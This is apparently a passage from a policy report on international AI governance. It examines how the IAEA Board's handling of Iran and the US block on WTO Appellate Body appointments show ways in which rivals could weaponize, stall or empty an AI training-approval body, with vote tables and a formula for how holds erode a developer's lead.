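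The Board had taken the two steps separately before. It found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 but waited until February 2006 to report it, after European negotiations had failed and Iran had broken the IAEA's seals at its Natanz enrichment plant.

The effect of a referral on the accused state depends on the Security Council. After the 2006 report, the Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed a series of sanctions when it refused (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). In 2026 two permanent members, Russia and China, supported Iran. In mid-September they vetoed an American draft on monitoring the sanctions, although eleven members voted for it (Massoud, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of*, 2026).

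According to Kayhan's *نشست شورای امنیت سازمان ملل در پی ارجاع پرونده ایران از آژانس* (2026), Russia and China opposed holding a meeting on the referral on 27 October but could not veto it because the Council treated the matter as procedural, and it voted 11–2 to go ahead. American officials had hoped to use the same procedural route around a Soviet veto in 1948. Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) quotes Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group calling the referral "an exercise in futility".

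### The tallies

The Board votes behind closed doors, and most of the recent figures come from diplomats who spoke to reporters afterwards. The IAEA published the June 2026 result in a footnote to the resolution. For September 2026, Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote* cites an official count of 23 votes in favour, and The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC* gives the full tally from diplomats.

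| Date | For | Against | Abstained | Opponents | Main decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | 22 | 1 | 12 | Venezuela | Found Iran in non-compliance |
| 4 February 2006 | 27 | 3 | 5 | Cuba, Syria, Venezuela | Reported Iran to the Security Council |
| 5 June 2024 | 20 | 2 | 12 | China, Russia | Called on Iran to explain uranium traces |
| 21 November 2024 | 19 | 3 | 12 | China, Russia, Burkina Faso | Censured Iran again and asked for a full assessment |
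| 12 June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | China, Russia, Burkina Faso | Found Iran in non-compliance again |
| 20 November 2025 | 19 | 3 | 12 | China, Russia, Niger | Demanded information on the uranium stockpile and access to sites |
| 10 June 2026 | 21 | 3 | 10 | China, Russia, Niger | Repeated the demands without a referral |
| 9 September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | China, Russia, Niger | Reported Iran to the Security Council |

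The table omits several other resolutions on Iran, including those of 2020 and 2022. Where a row adds up to fewer than 35, some members did not vote. DW counts two such members in June 2025. In September 2026 one member could not vote because it was behind on its dues, as ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) explains. An Iranian newspaper identified the member that missed the June 2026 vote as Venezuela, which had sided with Iran in the 2005 and 2006 votes. Venezuela's vote would not have changed any of the recent results.

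The same countries held seats on the Board for the last three votes, in November 2025, June 2026 and September 2026, because elected seats change hands only at the General Conference each September, after the Board's own September meeting. The majority still grew from 19 to 23, and abstentions fell by four.

By then, inspectors had gone more than a year without access, which could have persuaded some wavering states on the merits. American lobbying during a war with Iran could also have swayed them. The vote tallies alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

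### Iran's complaint

Iran objects partly to who writes the resolutions. Britain, France and Germany have sponsored all six since June 2024. The United States backed the first two and co-sponsored the other four. After the September vote, Iran's mission in Vienna complained that the Board had once again adopted a "political resolution" without consensus.

This is weak evidence of weaponization, because any member may draft a resolution and Iran lobbies for votes too. Iran International, a broadcaster critical of the government in Tehran, reported that Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi called his counterparts in six Board countries before the November 2024 vote to urge them to block the resolution. One of the six, Burkina Faso, voted against it.

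The complaint about the strikes is more serious. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the day after the Board found Iran in non-compliance, and the United States soon joined. The timing was similar in 2026, when, according to Bloomberg's report in Mint, a new war began a day after the IAEA reported renewed activity near the bombed sites. In a letter to the foreign ministers of Board members, quoted in Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections*, Araghchi asked whether the agency was again providing political cover for attacks. Iran's envoy in Vienna called the timing solid proof of the sponsors' "hidden agenda".

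Israel must have planned such a large air campaign well before the vote, so the resolution cannot have caused the plan, though it may have affected the date or made the attack easier to justify. Britain, France and Germany may also have had different aims from the United States. Even without proof of a conspiracy, a government can learn from June 2025 that an international body's finding can help an enemy justify force, and that the body cannot take the finding back or control how others use it. The MIRI draft treaty for AI would make that danger part of the system, because it lets a single party act against an unauthorized project.

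Iran also objects to the Board's silence about the strikes. Iran signed a safeguards agreement and opened its declared sites to inspectors, and then two nuclear-armed states bombed those sites. The June 2026 resolution supports part of this complaint. In it, the Board regrets that inspectors have had no access for nearly a year and lists what Iran must do, but never mentions the attacks. A reader who knew nothing else would assume that Iranian obstruction alone had cut off inspectors' access.

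NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access* quotes Iran's representative, who complained at the Security Council in October of a double standard that shields the aggressor and criticizes the victim. Russia and China have supported Iran on this point. Al-Manar, a Lebanese channel allied with Tehran, reports in *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’* that the three countries told the Board in November 2026 that full inspections could resume only after credible assurances against further attack.

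They also declared in September 2026 that the referral "lacks a legal basis" and risked politicizing a technical matter. Part of their legal case concerns Security Council resolutions from 2006 to 2010, which the 2015 nuclear deal suspended. Western governments say those resolutions came back into force in 2025, but Russia, China and Iran disagree.

If they are right, the Board should not have cited those resolutions when it recalled Iran's duty to stop enrichment. But the finding of non-compliance rests on Iran's safeguards agreement, which remains in force however the dispute about the Security Council is resolved. Iran's mission has gone further and called the Board's findings *ultra vires*, or beyond its powers, in Mehr News Agency's *Iran lashes out at IAEA BoG's "flawed resolutions"*. That claim is hard to reconcile with the Statute, which expressly provides for the Board to deal with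 non-compliance.

### What the inspectors found

Most of the evidence behind the June 2025 finding is older than the war. Inspectors had found particles of processed uranium at sites Iran had not declared, and they concluded that three of the sites were part of a structured, undeclared nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. At one of them, Turquzabad, Iran kept leftover material or heavily contaminated equipment from 2009 until 2018, then removed it. The agency does not know where it went. The agency also cannot account for an unknown amount of the uranium used in metal-making experiments between 1995 and 2000.

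Iran answered that it had declared everything. The Board called its explanations technically not credible and accused it of "sanitizing" locations, which means cleaning them up before inspectors could take samples. Iran also refused to apply a rule, known as modified Code 3.1, that requires a state to tell the IAEA about a new nuclear facility at the planning stage. By June 2025 the Board had already passed five resolutions since 2020 asking Iran to cooperate, so it is difficult to present the finding as an ambush.

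The agency is more worried about the enriched uranium than about the old traces. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and weapons use uranium enriched to about 90 per cent. The 2015 deal had capped enrichment at 3.67 per cent, but before the strikes Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 per cent. By the IAEA's yardstick, that was enough for ten weapons if enriched further. Grossi pointed out in 2025 that no other state without nuclear weapons was producing such material.

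The Board based its June 2025 finding against Iran on the country's failure to cooperate over undeclared material, not on its enrichment to 60 per cent. It recorded Grossi's concern about the stockpile in the resolution's preamble. Some public accounts conflate the two issues, which makes the legal case look simpler than it was.

The agency has been unable to track Iran's enriched uranium since June 2025, and in 2026 it told member states that it could give no information on the stockpile's "current size, composition or whereabouts". In a report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA acknowledged that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation, but said that it could not rule out diversion without Iran's cooperation (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power station in September but no other facility.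 A week after the report, the four sponsors accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*).

Iran replies that safe access to bombed buildings is physically impossible. That may be true of a collapsed enrichment hall, but it does not explain why Iran has not sent the agency an updated written account of its material. An unstated reason may be that hostile air forces could use a precise list of the uranium's locations to choose targets. In September 2026, President Trump was openly discussing an attack on a fortified mountain near Natanz. AI developers would face a milder version of this problem if an approval body asked them to disclose the location and security arrangements of their data centres.

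Iran has also reduced cooperation in response to the votes. After the June 2025 finding, it announced a new enrichment site and better centrifuges for its Fordow plant. After the November 2025 resolution, it cancelled an arrangement for resuming inspections at the bombed facilities, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Each censure therefore led to inspectors losing some of the access the Board was demanding, though Iran chose that response and might have restricted them anyway.

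### South Korea and Egypt

A fair body treats similar breaches alike, whoever commits them. In 2004 South Korea, an American ally, disclosed that its scientists had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000 without telling the IAEA. They produced only about 200 milligrams, but part of it reached 77 per cent, well above the level that later caused alarm when Iran reached it. Korean scientists had also separated a tiny amount of plutonium in the early 1980s.

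Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, called South Korea's failure to report its nuclear experiments a matter of serious concern. In November 2004 the Board agreed in a summary by its chair, but noted that the quantities were small and the experiments had apparently stopped. It did not pass a resolution or find South Korea in non-compliance.

Egypt, another American partner, came before the Board a few months later. It had failed to report uranium materials and several irradiation experiments. ElBaradei again reported concern, and the Board again made no finding.

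The Board could have found both countries in non-compliance and still treated them leniently. In March 2004 it had found Libya in non-compliance, but praised it for renouncing its weapons programme and reported it to the Security Council for information only. Pierre Goldschmidt, who headed the IAEA's safeguards department during the Korean and Egyptian cases, later criticized the Board for not finding either country in non-compliance. If a small quantity and a cooperative attitude can keep a breach from being ruled non-compliance, members must judge the offender in every future case, and they can easily let friendship affect their judgement.

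Iran's case did differ from the other two. By 2003 inspectors had learned that Iran had concealed nuclear work for about eighteen years, including the beginnings of an industrial centrifuge programme. South Korea's experiments were on a laboratory scale, and Seoul helped to resolve questions about them. An impartial Board could reasonably have treated Iran more severely, but using the word "non-compliance" for Iran and not for the other two would have been harder to justify.

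Politics has sometimes worked in Iran's favour too. In November 2003 the Board deplored Iran's breaches but did not call them non-compliance until almost two years later, which gave European governments time to negotiate. In December 2015, after the nuclear deal, the Board closed its inquiry into Iran's past weapons work, although the secretariat had just concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort before the end of 2003. The IAEA lists no resolutions on Iran between that decision and June 2020. The Western governments that later pressed for censure had supported the deal and wanted the matter settled.

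This pattern fits politicization better than a fixed hostility to Iran. The Board tends to be lenient when its leading members want leniency, whether because of an alliance or for another reason. The Korean and Egyptian cases do not show that the Board invented a breach to punish anyone.

### Pressure on India, and Iran's friends

The clearest allegation that a government bought or forced a vote concerns India. In July 2005 President George W. Bush promised India civilian nuclear trade. American law largely ruled out such trade because India had built nuclear weapons outside the NPT, so Congress had to change the law. That September India voted for the finding against Iran, although the two countries had friendly relations.

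Shortly before the February 2006 vote, David Mulford, the American ambassador in Delhi, said publicly that the agreement would die in Congress if India did not vote against Iran. The Indian government rejected any link between the agreement and its vote, and it voted with the United States again. A year later Stephen Rademaker, a former senior State Department official, said in Delhi that India's two votes had been coerced.

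Rademaker had no obvious reason to embarrass his former colleagues, so his remark is strong evidence of pressure, though weaker evidence about India's motives. A country with nuclear neighbours could sincerely oppose another nuclear power in the region, and Indian leaders said they had acted in the national interest. India's votes also did not decide the outcome, because both resolutions had majorities of more than twenty.

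The United States could make an unrelated benefit depend on how a country voted on Iran's compliance, and one of its ambassadors said so publicly. A country that controlled the supply of advanced chips could make the same kind of offer to members of an AI approval board that had no chip industry of their own.

Iran's supporters are open to the same suspicion. Russia and China abstained in September 2005 and voted in February 2006 to report Iran to the Security Council. In 2024 and 2025 they voted against much weaker measures, although Iran's stockpile had grown enormously and inspectors had found more undeclared sites. Their worsening relations with the West and closer ties with Tehran explain the change better than the bombing of Iran or the dispute over revived sanctions. Both countries had already opposed three resolutions before the first Israeli strike, and the sanctions dispute came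 later. The third opposing vote in most of the recent ballots came from Burkina Faso or Niger, whose military governments had both turned towards Moscow.

A more systematic test would compare every member's votes with the strength of the evidence in many cases, but the Board has found only about half a dozen countries in non-compliance since the early 1990s. With so few cases, and votes held in private, a statistical study could hardly separate the effect of alliances from that of evidence. The eight to twelve members that abstained in each recent vote, neither condemning Iran nor clearing it, are perhaps the most revealing group, because many of them had no obvious stake in the dispute.

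### Unfair or merely unwelcome

Much of what Iran calls weaponization was only a result that Iran disliked. Iran lost votes under rules it accepted when it joined the IAEA, on draft resolutions its opponents were entitled to write. The June 2025 finding rested on years of inspection, and Iran had repeated chances to explain the uranium traces. The evidence of uranium particles and missing equipment would have been the same if states friendly to Iran had sponsored the resolution.

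Iran was treated unfairly in some ways. The Board avoided a finding against South Korea and Egypt when it could have made a mild one. In June 2026 it set out Iran's duties towards the bombed sites in a text that did not mention the bombing. The United States, which had taken part in the bombing, helped to write that text. American officials also tied India's votes to a trade agreement. All this gives other countries good reason to doubt that the Board would judge them by the same standard, although it does not make the technical findings false.

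The strikes do not fit clearly under either heading. The Board did not order or authorize them, and nothing in the record shows that the members who voted for the finding wanted an attack. If the United States supported the resolution partly to make an attack easier to justify, one sponsor was weaponizing the Board even though the finding was correct. A rival on an AI board could likewise weaponize it without inventing a safety problem, by searching an opponent's applications for real faults and overlooking the same faults in its allies' applications.

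This suggests a safeguard of requiring the body to treat like cases alike and to publish its reasons whenever it departs from an earlier decision. That requirement would have forced the Board to explain why South Korea's breach did not count. However, a body bound by a lenient precedent may find it harder to act on a more dangerous case later.

### Differences from an AI approval body

The IAEA's Board judges whether states have kept their promises, but it does not license their nuclear programmes. Iran never needed the Board's consent to build centrifuges, and it kept enriching uranium through years of censure until bombs damaged its plants. If the Board fails to act, the accused state carries on as before. If an AI training run needed a vote in favour, a group of members too small to censure Iran might be large enough to block the run. A later section applies such rules to the recent tallies,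 which would look quite different under them.

The evidence also differs. Two honest laboratories will usually agree on whether a particle is enriched uranium, but forecasts about an AI model that has not yet been trained give rivals more room to disguise hostility. In this respect, the danger is probably greater than the Iranian record suggests.

In another respect, the Iran case may overstate the risk that rivals would weaponize an AI approval process. Iran had no vote on the Board and three supporters against a large majority. The United States or China would sit on almost any AI board and would have allies, money and the ability to walk out. Smaller countries with ambitious AI companies are closer to Iran's position, though few have such determined enemies.

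The Board's record offers little direct evidence of how an AI approval body would treat a leading power, because the Board has rarely had to judge one. The NPT lets the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France keep nuclear weapons, and they accept IAEA inspections voluntarily and only at sites they choose to offer. An AI approval body would have to rule on American and Chinese projects from the start.

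## Blocked appointments at the World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization (WTO) administers the main global trade agreements for its 166 members. From 1995 its appeal court, the Appellate Body, ruled on the trade measures of leading powers, including the United States and the European Union, as well as those of small countries. The court has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, because the United States will not agree to appoint new judges. The WTO's rules allowed the United States to block the court in this way without winning a vote to close it.

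### Consensus for judges, reverse consensus for rulings

A WTO case begins when one government complains about another's trade measures. If talks fail, a panel, usually of three people, examines the complaint and writes a report, which either side can appeal to the Appellate Body on points of law. The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* (1994) gives the Appellate Body seven judges (officially "members"), three of whom hear each appeal. Judges serve four-year terms, can be reappointed once, and must have no ties to any government.

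All WTO members sit on the Dispute Settlement Body, which appoints the judges and adopts their rulings. It normally acts by consensus, so one objection can stop a decision. The negotiators reversed this for rulings. An Appellate Body report takes effect unless every government agrees, within 30 days, to reject it. Rejection would require the consent of the government that won the case, so in practice nobody can block a ruling.

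Reverse consensus also prevents an accused government from stopping a case at the start. The government can block the first request for a panel but not the second. India blocked a Chinese request about solar and technology products in May 2026, and the panel went ahead in June, according to Kanth (2026), *US again extends Appellate Body paralysis amid DSS reform talks*.

Appointments of appeal judges kept the ordinary consensus rule. The treaty requires that "vacancies shall be filled as they arise", but it does not name anyone to fill them if governments disagree. For panels, either side can ask the WTO's Director-General to choose the panelists if the two sides cannot agree within 20 days. A single government could therefore do almost nothing to stop a panel or a ruling, but it could keep an appeal judge's seat empty indefinitely.

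### How the court emptied

At first, the United States used this power sparingly. The Obama administration refused second terms to some judges, including one in 2016. The United States did not object when the governments later filled those seats by consensus, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body*. The court kept working, but sitting judges could now see that they might be denied a second term for displeasing the United States.

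In 2017 the Trump administration began blocking the selection of replacements altogether. By October of that year the court had two vacancies and expected a third at the end of December, which IP-Watch (2017) said would bring it "dangerously close" to its minimum. Third World Network reported that in 2018 some 67 members jointly asked to fill the three empty seats and the United States refused. The proposal described in *U.S. continues block of Appellate Body appointments* would only have set up a selection committee, collected names within 30 days and produced recommendations within 60. By then four seats were empty, and two of the three remaining judges were due to leave in December 2019. The court lost its quorum of three on 11 December.

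The United States did not have to remove anybody to disable the court. Because each term lasts four years, a WTO member that blocks every appointment and renewal can empty a full court within four years, and can disable it sooner, once five of the seven seats are vacant. Each refusal took only a short statement at a regular meeting. No government lost a case on the day a seat fell vacant, which probably made it harder for other members to organize a response.

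The Biden administration kept the block in place, and so has the second Trump administration. On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the selection process begin, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States again declined, which was enough to block the proposal because the decision requires consensus. The proposal has about twice as many sponsors as in 2018, and they now make up roughly four-fifths of the membership.

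### Appeals into the void

Once a government appeals a panel's report, the other governments cannot adopt the report until the appeal is complete. The appeal court has no judges to complete it, so the report remains unadopted and the losing government has no ruling to carry out. Trade officials call this an appeal "into the void". The director of the WTO's legal affairs division counted 25 such appeals in September 2026 and put the past year's total at four, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026).

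The United States lodged one such appeal in February 2026, after a panel upheld China's complaint about certain tax credits in the Inflation Reduction Act, an American law that subsidizes clean energy. The panel's report had reached members on 30 January, and the appeal took its adoption off the agenda for a meeting on 24 February, according to a WTO bulletin reposted by a Shanghai university (SUFE, *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles*). The United States escaped a ruling because its own blocks on appointments had left the Appellate Body with no judges to hear the appeal. At the same meeting, it blocked appointments for the 95th time (Kanth 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*).

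American officials defended the appeal on the merits, saying the panel had missed an opportunity to address China's use of non-market policies to dominate important industries. The European Union (EU) agreed that the ruling showed the need for an appeal review. If both were right that the panel had erred, a working Appellate Body could have corrected the error, but without one, the appeal suspended the whole report.

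Other governments have also appealed rulings to the Appellate Body, which cannot hear appeals because one member blocks appointments. Any government that loses a case can avoid the ruling this way. In October 2025 a panel ruled against EU duties on stainless steel from Indonesia, and in November both sides appealed parts of the ruling. The EU appealed even though it is the main backer of an alternative to such appeals, which it says it repeatedly asked Indonesia to join.

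WTO Director-General Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala calls the idea that the system has stopped working "the biggest, most frustrating myth" in The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). Some evidence supports her. Members had brought 55 new cases by October 2026 despite the paralysis. In the two years to March 2026, they adopted five panel reports without an appeal and resolved eight other disputes themselves, according to a WTO release on EIN Presswire, *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*.

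But governments bring far fewer cases than they used to. The WTO numbers complaints in order, and a recent Brazilian complaint against American duties is number 646. About 590 of those came in the 25 years before the paralysis, or roughly 24 a year, compared with about eight a year since. Governments may have had other reasons to hold back, but a complainant has less reason to spend years on a case if it expects the loser to appeal to a body that can't hear the appeal.

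The lack of a working appeals body can also weaken a government that has already won its case. In April 2023 a WTO panel found in favour of Taiwan, which the WTO calls Chinese Taipei, in a dispute about Indian tariffs on technology goods. Three years later the report had still not been adopted. Third World Network reported that the two sides had postponed adoption eight times and then obtained a further delay until 27 October 2026, which they described as time to negotiate. If Taiwan had pressed for adoption instead, India could have appealed and left Taiwan without a binding ruling.

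### The American complaint and the reply

The United States says the judges broke the rules first. The dispute treaty forbids rulings that "add to or diminish the rights and obligations" in the trade agreements. In *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), the Office of the US Trade Representative calls this limit vital to American sovereignty because it keeps the country from being subject to rules that Congress has not approved. In 2018 American diplomats also accused the Appellate Body of reviewing and reversing panels' findings of fact, although appeals should cover only questions of law.

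In October 2026 the United States identified 56 examples, dating from 2000 to 2019, of what it regards as judges exceeding their mandate. A month later it told the other members that the breaches had become systemic and that no one had acted on them. The complaint leads naturally to the conclusion that blocking appointments was its only remedy, although the WTO's summary of the meeting does not record the United States saying so. Appointments were the only area where it could act alone. Under reverse consensus, a losing government could not stop a ruling it thought unlawful, and no higher court could overrule the Appellate Body. Members could seek an authoritative interpretation of the agreements, but to use this right against the judges, the United States would have needed support from governments that had gained from the rulings.

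This argument deserves some weight because U.S. presidents of both parties have blocked judges, which suggests a lasting grievance rather than one administration's tactic. The blocking also points to a design flaw, since the negotiators made rulings so hard to resist that a powerful member with a serious objection had every reason to block appointments instead.

Colombia and its co-sponsors reply that talks about reform are no reason to stop the court and that members have a legal duty to fill vacancies. The treaty's wording supports them, but the duty falls on the Dispute Settlement Body as a whole, which can act on appointments only if the United States agrees, so nobody can enforce it. The EU adds that since December 2019 the WTO has no longer guaranteed binding and impartial settlement of disputes with a right of appeal. The block therefore takes that guarantee away from countries that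 had no part in the American quarrel. The United States loses it too, though it has filed 124 complaints, more than any other member.

If the United States wanted a narrower court, it would by now have good reason to describe one. It says it spent years trying to identify reforms and found that members held "vastly different perspectives". But the paper on dispute settlement that it circulated in July 2023 contained no proposals, according to *WTO reform talks from 2022* (2026), a timeline by Peter Ungphakorn and Robert Wolfe on the Trade β Blog. Members missed their own deadline at the end of 2024, and the timeline records no movement on the subject since. By April 2026, American officials were asking whether a reformed system was possible at all.

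The block does not quite fit this report's definition of weaponization, because it grew out of a dispute with judges and has hurt American allies as much as China. But once the court was empty, that became useful against a rival, as the tax-credit case showed. A member of an AI approval body might likewise block appointments over a sincere disagreement about safety rules, then discover that the vacancy also delays a competitor.

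### An arrangement among the willing

In March 2020, 16 WTO members set up a replacement, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), according to WTO Plurilaterals' *The MPIA*. They used Article 25 of the dispute treaty, which allows governments to settle disputes by arbitration. Participants agree in advance to take any appeal between them to arbitrators drawn at random from a standing pool of ten. The United States does not take part, so it cannot empty the pool by blocking appointments.

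By September 2026 the MPIA had 62 members and covered 60.4 per cent of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*. The EU and its 27 member states account for 28 of them, and Japan, Britain, Canada and Brazil also belong. Of the two powers that matter most for AI, China has joined but the United States has not.

By March 2026 the arrangement had resolved two appeals, one over Colombian duties on frozen fries from Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands, and the other between the EU and China over patents. In early 2026 Colombia was still completing the required changes but expected to finish before March, according to SUFE's *Members consider request for panel to examine Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles*. Okonjo-Iweala argues that the number of appeals is the wrong measure, because the arrangement's main achievement is that its members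 have given up appealing into the void against each other. This is plausible, since a loser that cannot escape a ruling may prefer to settle. But two appeals in six years are little evidence of how a major power would behave after an expensive defeat.

The MPIA cannot bind outsiders because arbitration requires both governments' consent. In the WTO's *Supporting the Rules-Based Multilateral Trading System* (2026), the participating ministers claim binding settlement only for "disputes among us". China can use the arrangement against the EU, but it could not use it to preserve its victory over the American tax credits because the United States is not a participant. India and Indonesia are also outside. The 60.4 per cent figure presumably includes the participants' trade with such countries, in which case the MPIA protects a smaller share of trade than the figure suggests.

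A government outside the interim appeal arrangement can still agree to arbitration in a single case. In June 2026 the EU announced an agreement with Indonesia over palm oil that allows an appeal to arbitrators. Governments will make such agreements when both expect to gain, but one that expects to lose has little reason to give up the option of blocking a ruling by appealing to an Appellate Body that cannot hear the case.

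Sixty-two countries can usefully settle trade disputes among themselves without the United States. A similar arrangement for approving AI would be harder to sustain. If either the United States or China stayed out, its developers could train the most capable models without permission while the participants' developers waited for approval. The delay would give the outsider a commercial and military advantage, and some participants would probably leave.

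### Posts and budgets at an AI approval body

An objector could block appointments to the Appellate Body's seven seats. An AI approval body would need many more appointments and regular decisions. In the MIRI draft, the Executive Council makes several of these, and either founding government can block its decisions. The following table assumes that the approval body makes all such decisions by consensus.

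| Decision that needs consent | Effect if one member withholds it |
|---|---|
| Appointing or renewing the Director-General | Nobody has clear authority to assign staff, sign decisions or act in an emergency |
| Appointing technical assessors | Safety cases wait unread |
| Appointing or accrediting inspectors | Runs that need an inspector's signature cannot start |
| Appointing appeal judges | Applicants cannot challenge a refusal |
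| Adopting the budget | Staff leave and testing stops, even if every post is full |
| Confirming an emergency change to the computation threshold | The old threshold returns, after thirty days under the MIRI draft |
| Updating the list of permitted training techniques | Developers cannot use new methods |
| Admitting new members | Countries with growing AI industries have no say |

The budget may be the easiest of these to abuse. A member that rejects every candidate for Director-General attracts attention, but one that asks for lower spending can present itself as thrifty. Partial cuts would do a lot of damage, because testing models takes expensive computing power and AI companies can offer assessors much higher salaries. The body would stay open but process fewer applications. The IAEA approves budgets by a two-thirds vote, so a single country can't block funding for inspectors, but the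 MIRI draft has no such protection.

The effect of an empty panel on applicants depends on the default rule, which determines what happens when the body gives no answer. If silence means refusal, an empty panel stops every training run above the threshold, including those of the state that emptied it. A country in the lead would therefore hesitate to empty the panel, but a country that was behind, had just finished a large run, or was training a model in secret might welcome a general freeze.

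If AI systems are approved automatically when the panel does not rule, an empty panel cannot stop any of them. A government that wants no oversight would then have a reason to block appointments. Similarly, a country that loses a WTO dispute can keep the disputed trade measure in place by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members. Under this rule, the United States could get the "permissionless innovation" it favours by rejecting candidates for the AI panel, without leaving the treaty. Automatic approval best protects developers from a hostile rival, but it also makes it easiest for an unwilling member to end safety checks.

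An objector could also move faster at an AI body than the United States did at the WTO. The WTO judges' terms ended at different times, so the block took more than two years to disable the court. Under the MIRI draft, a single objection at the end of the Director-General's term would leave the top post vacant. Staggered terms for assessors would prevent a sudden closure, but an objector who kept blocking replacements could still empty the panel.

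### Repairs and the objections to them

The simplest repair is to extend terms automatically until successors arrive, so that a blocked appointment doesn't leave a seat empty. But any member that likes the present officials would then have a reason to block their successors, and a four-year appointment may become indefinite. Extensions also wouldn't fill the seats of officials who die or resign. The Appellate Body tried a limited version, letting judges finish appeals they had begun before their terms expired. The United States objected that only the member governments could extend a judge's term, so a treaty would have to authorize extensions explicitly from the start.

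Negotiators could instead approve a reserve list of candidates when they set up the body, which would then fill vacancies from the list by lot. The MPIA's pool of ten arbitrators is similar. Random selection also makes it hard for a government to place a friendly assessor on a particular case. But members must first agree on the list, and an objector can wait for it to run out and then block its renewal. AI expertise also goes out of date quickly, and a specialist who was independent when members approved the list may be working for an applicant three years later.

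A treaty can also let an outside person make appointments after a deadline, as the WTO does for its panels. The best evidence for this remedy is that the same governments, with the same quarrels, have kept appointing panels throughout the years in which they could not appoint a single appeal judge. A complainant needs only the Director-General's decision to get a panel, so the United States could not block panels by objecting to names. But the person who chooses must also be appointed. The Trump administration held up Okonjo-Iweala's selection as Director-General in late 2020, and she took office only after the Biden administration dropped the objection. An AI treaty could give the choice to the holder of an office in another institution, but rivals would then compete to influence that office.

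WTO members have also discussed making panel reports final. This would leave no appeal court to disable, but also no way to correct a bad panel decision. The EU had pointed out the need for such correction in the tax-credit case. Under the same rule, an AI developer could not appeal a mistaken refusal by the first assessors.

The most direct fix is to appoint judges by vote. *Breaking the Impasse of Appointing Members of the WTO Appellate Body* argues for doing this in the General Council, the WTO's main standing body, where a majority could fill seats that the Dispute Settlement Body cannot. The article responds to members' concerns that a vote would damage the habit of consensus and give up leverage for reform. As a compromise, it proposes appointing fewer than seven judges, enough to restart the court while leaving something to negotiate over.

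The 132 sponsors seem to be enough of a majority for such a vote, but members have not used it in almost seven years. The Trade β Blog's timeline notes broad agreement among members that they should keep deciding by consensus. Many governments probably value their own power to object more than they resent how the United States uses it. They may also doubt that the United States would obey judges appointed over its objections.

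Appointing an AI body's assessors by majority vote would revive the fear that Andrei Gromyko expressed about the atomic authority in 1947. A bloc with enough votes could lawfully fill every assessor's post with people the other side distrusts. Negotiators could require separate majorities among the American and Chinese camps, so that neither could fill the panel alone. But either camp could then keep the posts empty. Although this would take more than one objector, a great power can usually find allies.

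## Delay without refusal

Vacant posts at an approval body slow every application. A rival that wants to delay only one can misuse the ordinary steps of a review, which leaves the applicant with no refusal to appeal. The rival's officials can keep asking for data, call for a second assessment, place a hold without giving a reason, or have the item moved to next month's meeting.

### The arithmetic of a lead

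For a developer that is only a few months ahead, a late approval may be worth little more than a refusal. A simple formula gives the effect of repeated holds:

Remaining lead = L − f × H × n

L is the lead in months, H is the length of each hold in months, n is the number of successive holds, and f is the share of the developer's progress that a hold stops. While a training run is on hold, the developer can still prepare data, test smaller models and install chips, so f will usually be below 1.

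Suppose, for illustration, that a developer leads by four months and its rival arranges four holds of two months each. If each hold stops half of the developer's progress, the developer loses 0.5 × 2 × 4, or four months, which is its entire lead. A member could easily place one hold when the company submits its file, another during the secretariat's assessment, a third before the board decides and a fourth over the conditions of approval. The company would get its permission after eight months without anyone having voted against it.

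The result depends heavily on f. The table keeps the four two-month holds and compares the four-month lead with a seven-month lead, Finke's estimate of how far American models are ahead of Chinese ones.

| Share of progress stopped (f) | Months left of a 4-month lead | Months left of a 7-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.75 | −2 | 1 |
| 1 | −4 | −1 |

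A negative figure means the rival has moved ahead. The value of f would be low for a company with many smaller projects and high for one that had built a data centre for a single enormous run. It may also rise as developers use their newest models to help build the next ones, because a hold would then deprive them of a research tool as well as a product.

Leads between companies are probably shorter than the lead between the two countries. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic and OpenAI, both American, released competing flagship models in the same month. Release dates are a crude guide to leads, but a two-month hold with f at 0.5 would erase a one-month lead. Governments might therefore be tempted to delay an ally's company as well as an enemy's.

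The formula applies only if the rival keeps working at full speed. If both sides face equal holds, the lead stays the same. The formula also leaves out the time a developer might recover by using the wait to plan a better run. A hold imposed in good faith sets the applicant back as much as a malicious one of the same length.

### Holds on Iraq's imports

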